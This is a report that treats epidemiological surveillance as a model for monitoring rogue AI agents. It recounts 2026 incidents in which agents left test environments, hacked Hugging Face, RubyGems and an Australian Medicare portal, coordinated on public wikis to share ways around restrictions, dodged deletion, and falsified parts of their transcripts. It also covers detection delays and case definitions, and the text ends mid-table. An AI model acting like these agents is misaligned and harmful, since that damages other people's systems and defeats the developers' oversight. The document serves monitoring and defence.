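# Disease surveillance and cyber threat sharing as templates for monitoring rogue AI

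## Rogue AI agents and the working parts of a surveillance system

In public health and computer security, surveillance means continuously collecting, analysing and reporting data in order to act on a threat. Health agencies use it to find outbreaks while they are still small. Security teams use it to find intruders and malicious software, and they exchange what they learn with other firms, including competitors. AI agents that take unauthorised actions, sometimes on strangers' computers, are a newer threat that began to raise the same practical problems in 2026. Finding out how many such agents exist, and whether the number is rising, is much like counting influenza cases.

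### Agents, rogue agents and self-sustaining agents

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task by taking a series of actions, with little or no human direction between them. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, explains for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact that an agent receives resources such as internet access or a user's personal information and then carries out the task, often unsupervised. Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. They connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, and give it instructions. The model writes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. This loop runs until the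 task is finished or something stops it. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, by Yang, Shan and colleagues, proposes using agents to watch for outbreaks and describes their three functions as perceiving an environment, reasoning about it, and acting through tools.

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world that its developer (whoever built it) or operator (whoever set it to work) did not authorise. The definition includes quite minor incidents. Tuquero describes a man who asked his assistant in August 2026 to book a gym class; the agent booked classes several weeks beyond the permitted period and pushed another person off a waitlist. In a March 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, the AI researcher David Krueger listed an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and another that diverted computing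 power to mine cryptocurrency. In the more serious incidents of mid-2026, agents under test got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

Several writers dislike the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. A commentator whom Fortune (2026) quoted in August said of an incident at the AI company Anthropic that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This complaint is fair to headlines that suggest rebellion, but it applies less to a definition based on authorisation rather than motive. A person can tell an agent to win a hacking exercise without authorising it to attack a company outside the exercise, and an agent that does so has exceeded its permission whatever the explanation. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue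 AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, urges scepticism because the behaviour appeared during controlled safety evaluations. That limits what anyone can infer about agents in ordinary use, but the effects were not all confined to the evaluations. The same Fortune article reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found agents in its tests acting against real people.

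A self-sustaining agent is a rogue agent that obtains the computing power and money to keep running without its developer or any human operator. This is much harder than taking one unauthorised action, because large models run on expensive hardware, and the owner of that hardware can switch the agent off. The agents that escaped their tests in 2026 were still running on their developers' computers. To survive a shutdown, an agent would need a model to run on somewhere else. This could be a copy of its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), a model that anyone may download, or somebody else's model that it uses without permission. It would also need a supply of machines and a way to replace any that their owners reclaim. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the AI safety advocate Nate Soares suggests that agents might also escape or replicate with help from humans who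 trust them, though he said in August that "We're not there yet".

As of early December 2026, no public report had confirmed a self-sustaining agent. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, wrote in September that an escape "could be on the horizon", and Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. Some of the ingredients exist separately. Researchers have run an AI-driven worm that spread through a simulated network of 33 machines without human involvement, according to a June report in Fortune (2026). Researchers at Anthropic have warned that small models are getting good enough that worms built from them may soon copy themselves between poorly secured home devices, although today's versions do not yet work reliably, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on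 Their Own* (2026).

The nearest real case came to light in October 2026. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Symantec had found an agent, which they nicknamed Skynet, designed to carry out an entire attack without human intervention. Its instructions allowed it up to 100,000 steps without supervision, according to a Taiwanese news report, *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (商傳媒, 2026). The agent scanned the internet for unprotected AI systems to take over. The operation used captured systems to mine cryptocurrency, steal login credentials and recruit more systems, so each successful break-in could provide resources for the next.

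The design comes close to the definition of a rogue agent in how it obtains computing power and money, but not in its relationship to its operators. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers built the agent to seize other people's models, so it was doing what its operators wanted. That makes it a criminal tool, and it would be a rogue agent only if it departed from what the criminals intended. A design that could cover its own costs is also weaker evidence than a record of an agent that did. The case would be much harder to classify if the police arrested the builders and the agent kept operating.

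### The surveillance cycle

*Progress and challenges in infectious disease surveillance and early warning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of surveillance to fourteenth-century Venice, which tried to detect and keep out ships carrying infected people. The definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopted in 1986 requires ongoing, systematic collection, analysis and interpretation of data, tied to timely dissemination "to those who need to know", so a database that nobody acts on does not qualify. Surveillance has seven steps: defining a case, collecting data, detecting a signal, verifying it, notifying, sharing and responding.

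A **case definition** is the written set of criteria for deciding whether a sighting counts as suspected, probable or confirmed. Without a shared definition, two hospitals' totals cannot be added together. Health systems have one for influenza-like illness, and Yang and colleagues describe software that checks each patient visit against it, using the patient's complaint, examination findings and diagnostic codes, and counts the matches. Definitions in computer security are often looser. Symantec's researchers call their discovery "autonomous LLMjacking", meaning that an unsupervised agent takes over other people's language models. The term separates these attacks from those that a person directs, but an investigator would still need to know what evidence of autonomy is enough.

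**Collect data.** As plague spread through seventeenth-century London, parish clerks compiled the Bills of Mortality, weekly reports of deaths and their causes that readers could use to judge how bad the epidemic was. Security researchers commonly collect data with a honeypot, a decoy computer that has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is worth checking. During Symantec's analysis, its honeypots received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of separate internet addresses, 商傳媒 reports. One agent can send many requests through many addresses, so neither figure is a count of agents.

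**Detect a signal.** A signal is a departure from what the data normally look like. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of outbreak detection methods in which machine learning gave warning about five days earlier than fixed statistical thresholds. The security firm GreyNoise also had to find signals in a large volume of data when it ran a decoy AI system from October 2025 to January 2026. The decoy logged more than 91,000 attack sessions, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*, and the researchers identified two campaigns among them. In one, attackers tried to make AI servers connect to a machine the attackers controlled. In the other, two addresses sent very simple questions tens of thousands of times, apparently to map which models they could reach.

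**Verifying a signal** can be slow, and the explanation may turn out to be mundane. An illness with fever, headache and cough struck the Democratic Republic of the Congo from October 2024, but investigators did not identify it as acute respiratory infection complicated by malaria until December. Shen and colleagues attribute the delay to regional gaps in resources and diagnostic capability. Missing evidence causes similar problems in computer security. Darktrace, a security company, watched a customer's AI server download a file and then repeatedly contact a cryptocurrency mining service. The timing supported the judgement that someone had compromised the server. But without the server's own logs, the company could not confirm how the mining program had started or whether it had got in through an earlier remote login.

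**Notify.** A notification is a report that a law or agreement requires someone to make to an authority. In 1888, Italy made it compulsory to report 11 communicable diseases. In cybersecurity, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, alerted the FBI after detecting the attack that was later found to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Companies also make such reports voluntarily, but those are not notifications in the strict sense.

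**Sharing** sends the details to others who may face the same threat. After sequencing had identified the virus behind COVID-19, laboratories could develop diagnostic tests and vaccines. Shen and colleagues credit the open exchange of genetic data, through bodies such as the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, with making this kind of work possible. Microsoft (2026) did something similar for attacks on AI infrastructure. It describes the attacks product by product, separates what its analysts observed from their assessments and from other people's research, and declines to name the vulnerability used in one intrusion. This lets defenders elsewhere act on the observations without relying on guesses.

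**Respond.** When farm surveillance detects avian influenza, authorities can cull the infected flock before the virus reaches more birds or people. The response to the Symantec finding mostly consisted of advising AI service operators to limit outbound connections from machines that host models, guard access keys as high-value credentials, and require human review of an agent's sensitive actions. This is a weaker response than a cull because each operator can ignore the advice.

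The steps form a cycle because the next round of data should show whether the response worked. Yang and colleagues complain that in practice information often flows only from surveillance to warning, with little coming back to improve the intervention. They also argue that faster analysis alone is not enough, because uneven political will and bureaucratic friction use up the time that early detection gains.

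### Two kinds of surveillance and three measures of accuracy

Indicator-based surveillance collects routine counts of defined cases or measurements from fixed sources, such as weekly hospital admissions. It tracks known diseases well, and weeks can be compared because the counts come from the same places in the same form. It works poorly for new threats, which have no indicator yet. Event-based surveillance collects and verifies unstructured reports such as rumours, news and volunteers' findings. ProMED-mail, which circulates bulletins about outbreaks, is a long-running example. Event-based surveillance can detect an unfamiliar threat quickly, but unreliable sources cause false alarms.

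Much of what the public knew about rogue agents in 2026 came from event-based surveillance. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026), for instance, reported that researchers had found OpenAI's agents on at least 12 more websites. Such finds establish that something happened, but they make a poor time series because their number depends on who was looking and where. Public health has a related distinction between passive surveillance, which relies on doctors to report cases, and active surveillance, in which officials contact clinics and go through records. Passive surveillance is cheap and covers large populations but misses cases, while active surveillance gives better data but requires more staff.

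Three measures describe how well any of these systems performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true cases.

The measures trade off against each other. Operators who tire of false alarms raise the threshold for an alert, and then, as Yang and colleagues note, they may miss real events. In a comparison of outbreak detectors that they cite, one kind of machine learning reached 100% sensitivity, against 71% for traditional thresholds. But sensitivity alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector, because one that raised the alarm every day would also reach 100%.

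### Rare and shrinking, or growing?

Krueger wrote of his examples that one incident is a curiosity and "Three in three weeks is a pattern." Three incidents in three weeks are also what one would expect if agents had become much more common and each was as well behaved as before, or if journalists had started paying attention. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of cases that come to light is roughly a product:

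reported cases = exposure × rate × sensitivity

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a case could have occurred, such as the hours that agents spent running. The rate is how often an agent goes rogue per hour of running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports rise from 10 in one quarter to 20 in the next. If agents ran for twice as many hours and sensitivity stayed the same, the rate has not changed. If exposure stayed the same but sensitivity rose from 25% to 50% because investigators got better at searching, there were 40 actual cases in each quarter. A monitor that records only the reports cannot distinguish either situation from a real doubling in the rate.

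The number of rogue agents active at once also matters, and it depends on both the rate of new incidents and how long each agent lasts. For an agent on its developer's computers, that duration is largely the detection delay, which runs from the start of an event to when someone able to act discovers it, plus the time it takes to shut the agent down. Halving the delay would, other things equal, roughly halve the number of agents running at any moment.

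Self-sustaining agents would add a further term, because they might copy themselves. Perrigo's comparison with an invasive species fits here, because a population that arrives somewhere new can die out or establish itself. Epidemiologists measure this with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case produces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 agents. If each leaves an average of 1.1 successors before someone removes it, there are about 260 after ten generations. If each leaves 0.9, there are about 35. After one generation the totals are 110 and 90, and a monitor that finds only some of the agents could easily mistake one for the other.

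Besides a count of cases, a monitor needs to know the exposure, its own sensitivity, how long each agent survives, and how many copies each agent makes. Developers can supply the exposure for agents that run on their own machines, since they hold the usage records. Nobody would hold such records for an agent running on hijacked computers, so investigators would have to estimate how many copies were running from outside traces such as requests to decoys.

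## How the escaped agents of 2026 were found

Six incidents between March and October 2026 have enough known dates to measure how quickly anyone noticed AI agents acting without permission outside their test environments. Outside investigators or OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have linked five of them at least partly to the company. The sixth involved agents running on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

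The detection delay has no obvious end point in these cases, because the first people to notice could often delete what the agents had left behind but could not stop the agents, and some did not know that AI was involved. The table therefore lists both the days until the first known sighting and the days until the public learned of the incident.

| Incident | Start | First known sighting | Delay until sighting | Public learned | Delay until public |
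|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| urlquery.net traffic | 6 March or earlier | By 23 September, by Transluce | Up to 201 days from 6 March | 23 September | 201 days from 6 March |
| RubyGems | 5 May | 12 May, by RubyGems staff, as an attack | 7 days | 12 May (attack); 11 September (agents' role) | 7 days; 129 days |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 2 June, by a moderator, as spam | 9 days | 4 September | 103 days |
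| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September, by OpenAI | Up to 84 days | 23 September | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | Up to 2 days | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days; 10 days |
| Tencent-hosted fleet | 28 September | By 4 October, by Swarmchasers | Up to 6 days | 4 October | 6 days |

### Attacks that looked like spam

RubyGems is a public library where programmers download packages of Ruby code. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first agent's upload to 5 May and counts more than 2,000 packages uploaded on 11 and 12 May. The RubyGems team reacted within a day of the flood, stopping new sign-ups for four days and removing more than 500 malicious packages.

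The team did not know what was behind the uploads. A board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the library, called them a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026). Security companies were puzzled too, because the packages collected information that was already public on UK local government websites. Such data is more useful to an agent with a research question to answer than to a thief, who gains little from it. After sign-ups reopened, agents uploaded five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

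Kitts and colleagues published their explanation four months after the first upload, working from packages that were still publicly available. Hundreds of these had "oai" in their names. The packages also contained attempts to steal users' access keys, but the investigators could not tell whether any had succeeded. Kovacs (2026) wrote on 15 September, in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, that OpenAI was looking into the report. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that if OpenAI had indeed never told RubyGems about the attack, either the company still could not find it in its own logs or it had found it and kept quiet.

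Something similar happened on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) write that they believe its visitors were OpenAI agents answering timed questions that required online research. The agents were supposed only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it, made their first successful edit on 24 May, and went on to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

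A human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The moderator could see nearly everything that later investigators used, but it would have looked like vandalism to someone maintaining an old hobby site.

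OpenAI probably knew by then. Von Arx and colleagues found that internet addresses they associate with the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and that 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. Agent activity stopped on 22 June, except for a few edits on 1 and 2 July. If OpenAI discovered the activity on 21 June, it took 28 days to do so, and the public found out 75 days later. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials had learned of it weeks before publication.

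Published counts differ. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* nearly 17,000, and Von Arx and colleagues about 18,000 posts. The largest figure probably includes other sites, since the investigators write that the agents used several, with most of the activity on DseWiki. Even 18,000 may be too low, because the wiki does not reliably preserve very short edits and some deleted pages cannot be recovered.

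None of these figures is a count of agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves over six weeks, but an agent could have used several names or the same name as another agent.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face had the shortest delays of the OpenAI incidents, but it followed weeks of missed warnings. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an internal server from which agents under test could install software. Agents began leaving notes for one another on the server on 12 May, and by 26 May they were using it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May.

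On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server. On 5 July an alert led responders to an unauthorised administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, removed the exposed credentials and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

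These were true alarms, so sensitivity was not the main problem. Responders confirmed that something was wrong but treated it as a fault in one server. Some staff knew about the message board, but that information did not reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July response. It also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

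The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and ran commands on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data were safe. OpenAI's response to the agents began with an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems.

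On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but to measure what the models could do, the company had switched off many safeguards for the tests, so it was monitoring its most capable agents least closely.

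### Searching the public logs

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now researches AI, told Reuters that they found the activity on the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They noticed it because of the speed of the edits and the narrow technical questions, which resembled those in AI companies' tests. Server logs and the agents' names then pointed to OpenAI.

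Other people began searching within hours of Nightingale releasing its data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that organises on Discord. Kitts and colleagues credit him with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems, and they published that case a week after the wiki report.

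By 10 September the volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki. Axios cautions that most finds consisted of a handful of posts and that many lacked independent confirmation. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single news address tens of thousands of times. The requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read.

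Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, used a much larger log, the published scans of urlquery.net, a website that opens links in a browser to check whether they are safe. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to reach pages they could not open themselves. The evidence is strongest from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another. Bursts of simpler requests go back to November 2025, though the investigators are less sure that the same agents made them.

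Some of this traffic shared targets and methods with the wiki agents, and it fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. Cable and colleagues also found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government health agency. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks at the time, so their behaviour is harder to dismiss as a side effect of hacking tests. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but urlquery.net also offers private scans that outsiders cannot inspect.

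Asymmetric Security, a security company, then spent 48 hours investigating the Australian activity using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes requests found in urlquery.net's reports and in a web archive. Agents had probed other organisations' sites, including those of the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. They had also reached pre-release versions of some websites, although the data there were already public, as far as the investigators know.

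After this experience, the searchers found the next case much faster. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on Tencent's cloud that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service. Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October, six days after the activity began and four days before it ended. The investigators call the group a fleet because they found no sign that its agents were coordinating.

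Detection time fell from months to days, but this improvement may not carry over to other cases. The fleet used urlquery.net, where Transluce had publicly reported agent traffic eleven days earlier. An equally large fleet that used an unfamiliar service might have gone unnoticed for as long as the first one did.

### Inside the developer's records

Only one group of outsiders has published an investigation based on OpenAI's internal data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

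They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so the great majority never took part. But over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Investigators working from public logs could not have calculated either proportion, because those logs omit the agents that did not take part.

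To check how much they were missing, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts held a little over 90% of what those agents did there.

The check mattered because counting from the first sample alone would have missed many of the agents. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for traces of the intrusion. For the last visit, it searched for traces of the board itself and supplied 1,196, some of which were also in the first sample.

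Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI set the period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the affair. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, so the investigation cannot show whether such incidents are rare. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

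The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the agents under study.

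### What OpenAI disclosed

In July, after AI executives demanded more detail about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026). It published the report on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). These documents gave outsiders the dates of the missed warnings, which no public log could have supplied. They did not explicitly mention the German wiki, which became public nine days later.

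OpenAI replied that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. Although this explains the omission, it does not explain why there was no separate report on the wiki activity. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

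The Australian case became public soon afterwards. An OpenAI research model had entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and the company told Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent did reach non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that agents may have compromised three other government systems.

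Related evidence had been public since 21 June, when an agent posted a request on DseWiki for Australian prescription data. Majid and colleagues later found the preserved page. Anyone who understood the post would have known that agents were looking for Australian health statistics that week, though it did not reveal the Medicare breach.

### Accidental evidence

Outside investigators made nearly all their discoveries from records kept for other purposes, such as a wiki's edit history or a scanning service's reports. Majid and colleagues found that some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or inaccessible, so they would not rule out access to sensitive data. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, therefore goes too far in describing the swarm activity as fully traceable through public records.

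Four of the six incidents became public or were explained between 4 and 23 September, although much of the activity behind them took place in May and June. The September surge came mostly from better searching and delayed disclosure.

The outsiders looking for rogue agents had poor data. OpenAI's records were far better, since they included the agents' reasoning and showed which evaluation each agent belonged to. But OpenAI had no effective system for acting on those records until late July, and it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it. The busiest message board in these incidents, which held 70,000 messages and files, was on a private server where no volunteer could have found it.

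## Defining suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Outside investigators and OpenAI's staff worked from very different evidence, so they could combine their findings only by agreeing on what counts as a case and how certain they must be. Epidemiologists face this problem with every new disease, because a rural clinic and a national laboratory examine the same illness with different equipment. They sort cases into three tiers: suspected, probable and confirmed.

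### How a disease definition works

Disease case definitions combine up to three kinds of criteria. Clinical criteria cover signs of the illness, such as symptoms and scan results. Epidemiological criteria cover how the patient could have caught it, such as through travel to an affected area or contact with a known case. Laboratory criteria require a test that identifies the pathogen. A suspected case typically meets broad clinical and epidemiological criteria, and a confirmed case also has a positive test. Many definitions add a probable tier for patients whose illness and contacts strongly suggest the disease but who have no test result.

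China's first national definition of COVID-19, dated 15 January 2020, had six criteria, which Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, set out:

1. a link to Wuhan or to a wet market there
2. symptoms such as fever
3. blood cell counts that suggested a viral infection
4. signs of pneumonia on a chest scan
5. no improvement after antibiotics
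6. a sample from the airways whose full genome closely matched the new virus.

A patient who met the first five was a suspected case, and the genome match made the case confirmed.

Officials can act well before a case is confirmed. According to *Epidemiology of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, Wuhan's hospitals found the first four reported cases on 29 December 2019 under the heading "unexplained pneumonia", when no definition of the disease existed. *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19) in China* describes rules that also required Chinese counties to investigate and report clusters of cases that were only suspected. Someone isolated with what turns out to be ordinary pneumonia loses a few days, but an infected patient left on an open ward can start an outbreak.

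In February 2020 Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had more patients than it could test. The government added a "clinically diagnosed" category, which worked as a probable tier. Patients with the right symptoms and pneumonia on a scan counted as cases without a virus test. Hospitals could isolate and treat them at once and save tests for finding cases in the community. The government dropped the category within about a week, when it judged it had enough tests for everyone.

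### Seven definitions in seven weeks

The clinically diagnosed category was one of several changes to the case definition. Tsang and colleagues estimated how much each new version raised the share of infections officially counted as cases. They assumed that infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns of 23 January and followed a different trend afterwards. They attributed any further jump in reported cases around the date of a new version to the change in definition.

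| Version | In force, 2020 | Main change | Estimated effect on share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–17 January | Six criteria | Starting point |
| 2 | 18–21 January | Dropped the antibiotic criterion; accepted a PCR test, which is simpler than sequencing | 7.1 times |
| 3 | 22–26 January | Changed only the severity categories | None |
| 4 | 27 January–3 February | Accepted links to other affected areas; required two of three clinical signs | 2.8 times |
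| 5 | 4–17 February | Added clinically diagnosed cases in Hubei | 4.2 times |
| 6 | 18 February–2 March | Removed clinically diagnosed cases | Not estimated |
| 7 | From 3 March | Accepted antibody tests | Not estimated |

Multiplying these estimates implies that version 5 captured about 80 times as large a share of infections as version 1. Tsang and colleagues calculate that if version 5 had applied throughout, with enough tests, China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February (plausible range 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the official total of 55,508. The gap was largest in the early weeks. Using their model, they estimate about 11,000 infections in Wuhan by 1 January, compared with 114 in the official data.

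The changes in case definition also made the epidemic seem to grow faster than it did. Before the lockdown, cases in Wuhan appeared to double every 4.5 days, but after adjustment for the changes they doubled every 8.7 days. The adjustment also lowered the estimated reproduction number for the three regions in the model from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

Only one change in case definition was obvious in the daily figures. Hubei started using version 5 on 12 February, and China reported 19,198 cases in two days, which *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* treats as an outlier. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* found no abrupt jumps at the other changes, judged those changes relatively minor and did not adjust for them. If Tsang and colleagues are right, that was a mistake, because a more sensitive definition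 can look like faster growth when cases are already rising quickly.

The exact multipliers are less certain than the direction of the bias. The model assumed that each change had the same effect everywhere, but the clinically diagnosed category applied only in Hubei, so the estimate of 50,000 cases in the rest of China, against a reported 13,000, is especially doubtful. A narrow early definition is also not evidence of concealment. Doctors knew little about mild cases in January, and the first definition suited investigators who were trying to find the source of the outbreak. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, warned against using the study to allege a cover-up.

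Requiring a link to Wuhan helped with that search but excluded infections with no such link. People looking for rogue agents could make the same mistake. Wiedermann-Möller, the volunteer who searched for names and phrases that the wiki agents had reused, told Axios that the wiki "could be like one island" among others. His method finds agents that resemble a known swarm, so a case definition that required this resemblance would exclude unrelated swarms.

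### Four kinds of rogue activity

"Rogue AI" also covers events too different for a single definition. Sourbut separates four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which the developer runs the agent. Both have happened, and Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example. He considers the other two types hypothetical but perhaps close. They are full escape, in which an agent would operate beyond its developer's reach, and insider infiltration, in which an agent would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it.

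Each type has its own unit of counting and its own best witness. The table is an illustration and not part of Sourbut's scheme.

| Type | What to count | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Organisations whose systems an agent entered | The owner of the system |
| Breaking out | Agents that left their permitted environment | The developer |
| Full escape | Copies running beyond the developer's control | Cloud companies and owners of hijacked computers |
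| Insider infiltration | Trusted agents that worked against the organisation | The organisation that gave them access |

In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents attacked one company. A total that combined breakouts and break-ins would consist almost entirely of breakouts, so a later year with ten victims and 50 agents would look like an improvement.

Even within one type, the count depends on the unit. The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the tests, spread across 10 runs. It cautions that these were not 19 separate incidents, because most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The total could be 19, 10 or a handful, depending on whether the institute counts actions, runs or connected episodes.

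Several existing schemes sort incidents by something other than certainty. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) groups headlines by cause: agents that exploited weak containment, a misconfigured evaluation, misplaced trust in a host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy. The cause is worth recording, but separately from certainty, just as a hospital records how a patient caught a disease separately from whether the patient has it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores deception and overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. An outsider with only a web log cannot judge what an agent knew, so a definition that volunteers could use should not depend on it.

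The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out a severity scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms for controlling AI. Severity is separate from certainty, so a suspected case can be an emergency while a confirmed one is trivial, like the unwanted gym bookings of August 2026.

### An illustrative definition for agents

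A case definition for agents could follow the disease model. Behaviour visible to outsiders would replace symptoms, links to known agents or developers would replace contact with a patient, and records of the agent's run or a recovered copy of the agent would replace the laboratory test. The criteria below are invented for illustration.

| Tier | Rogue agent | Self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|
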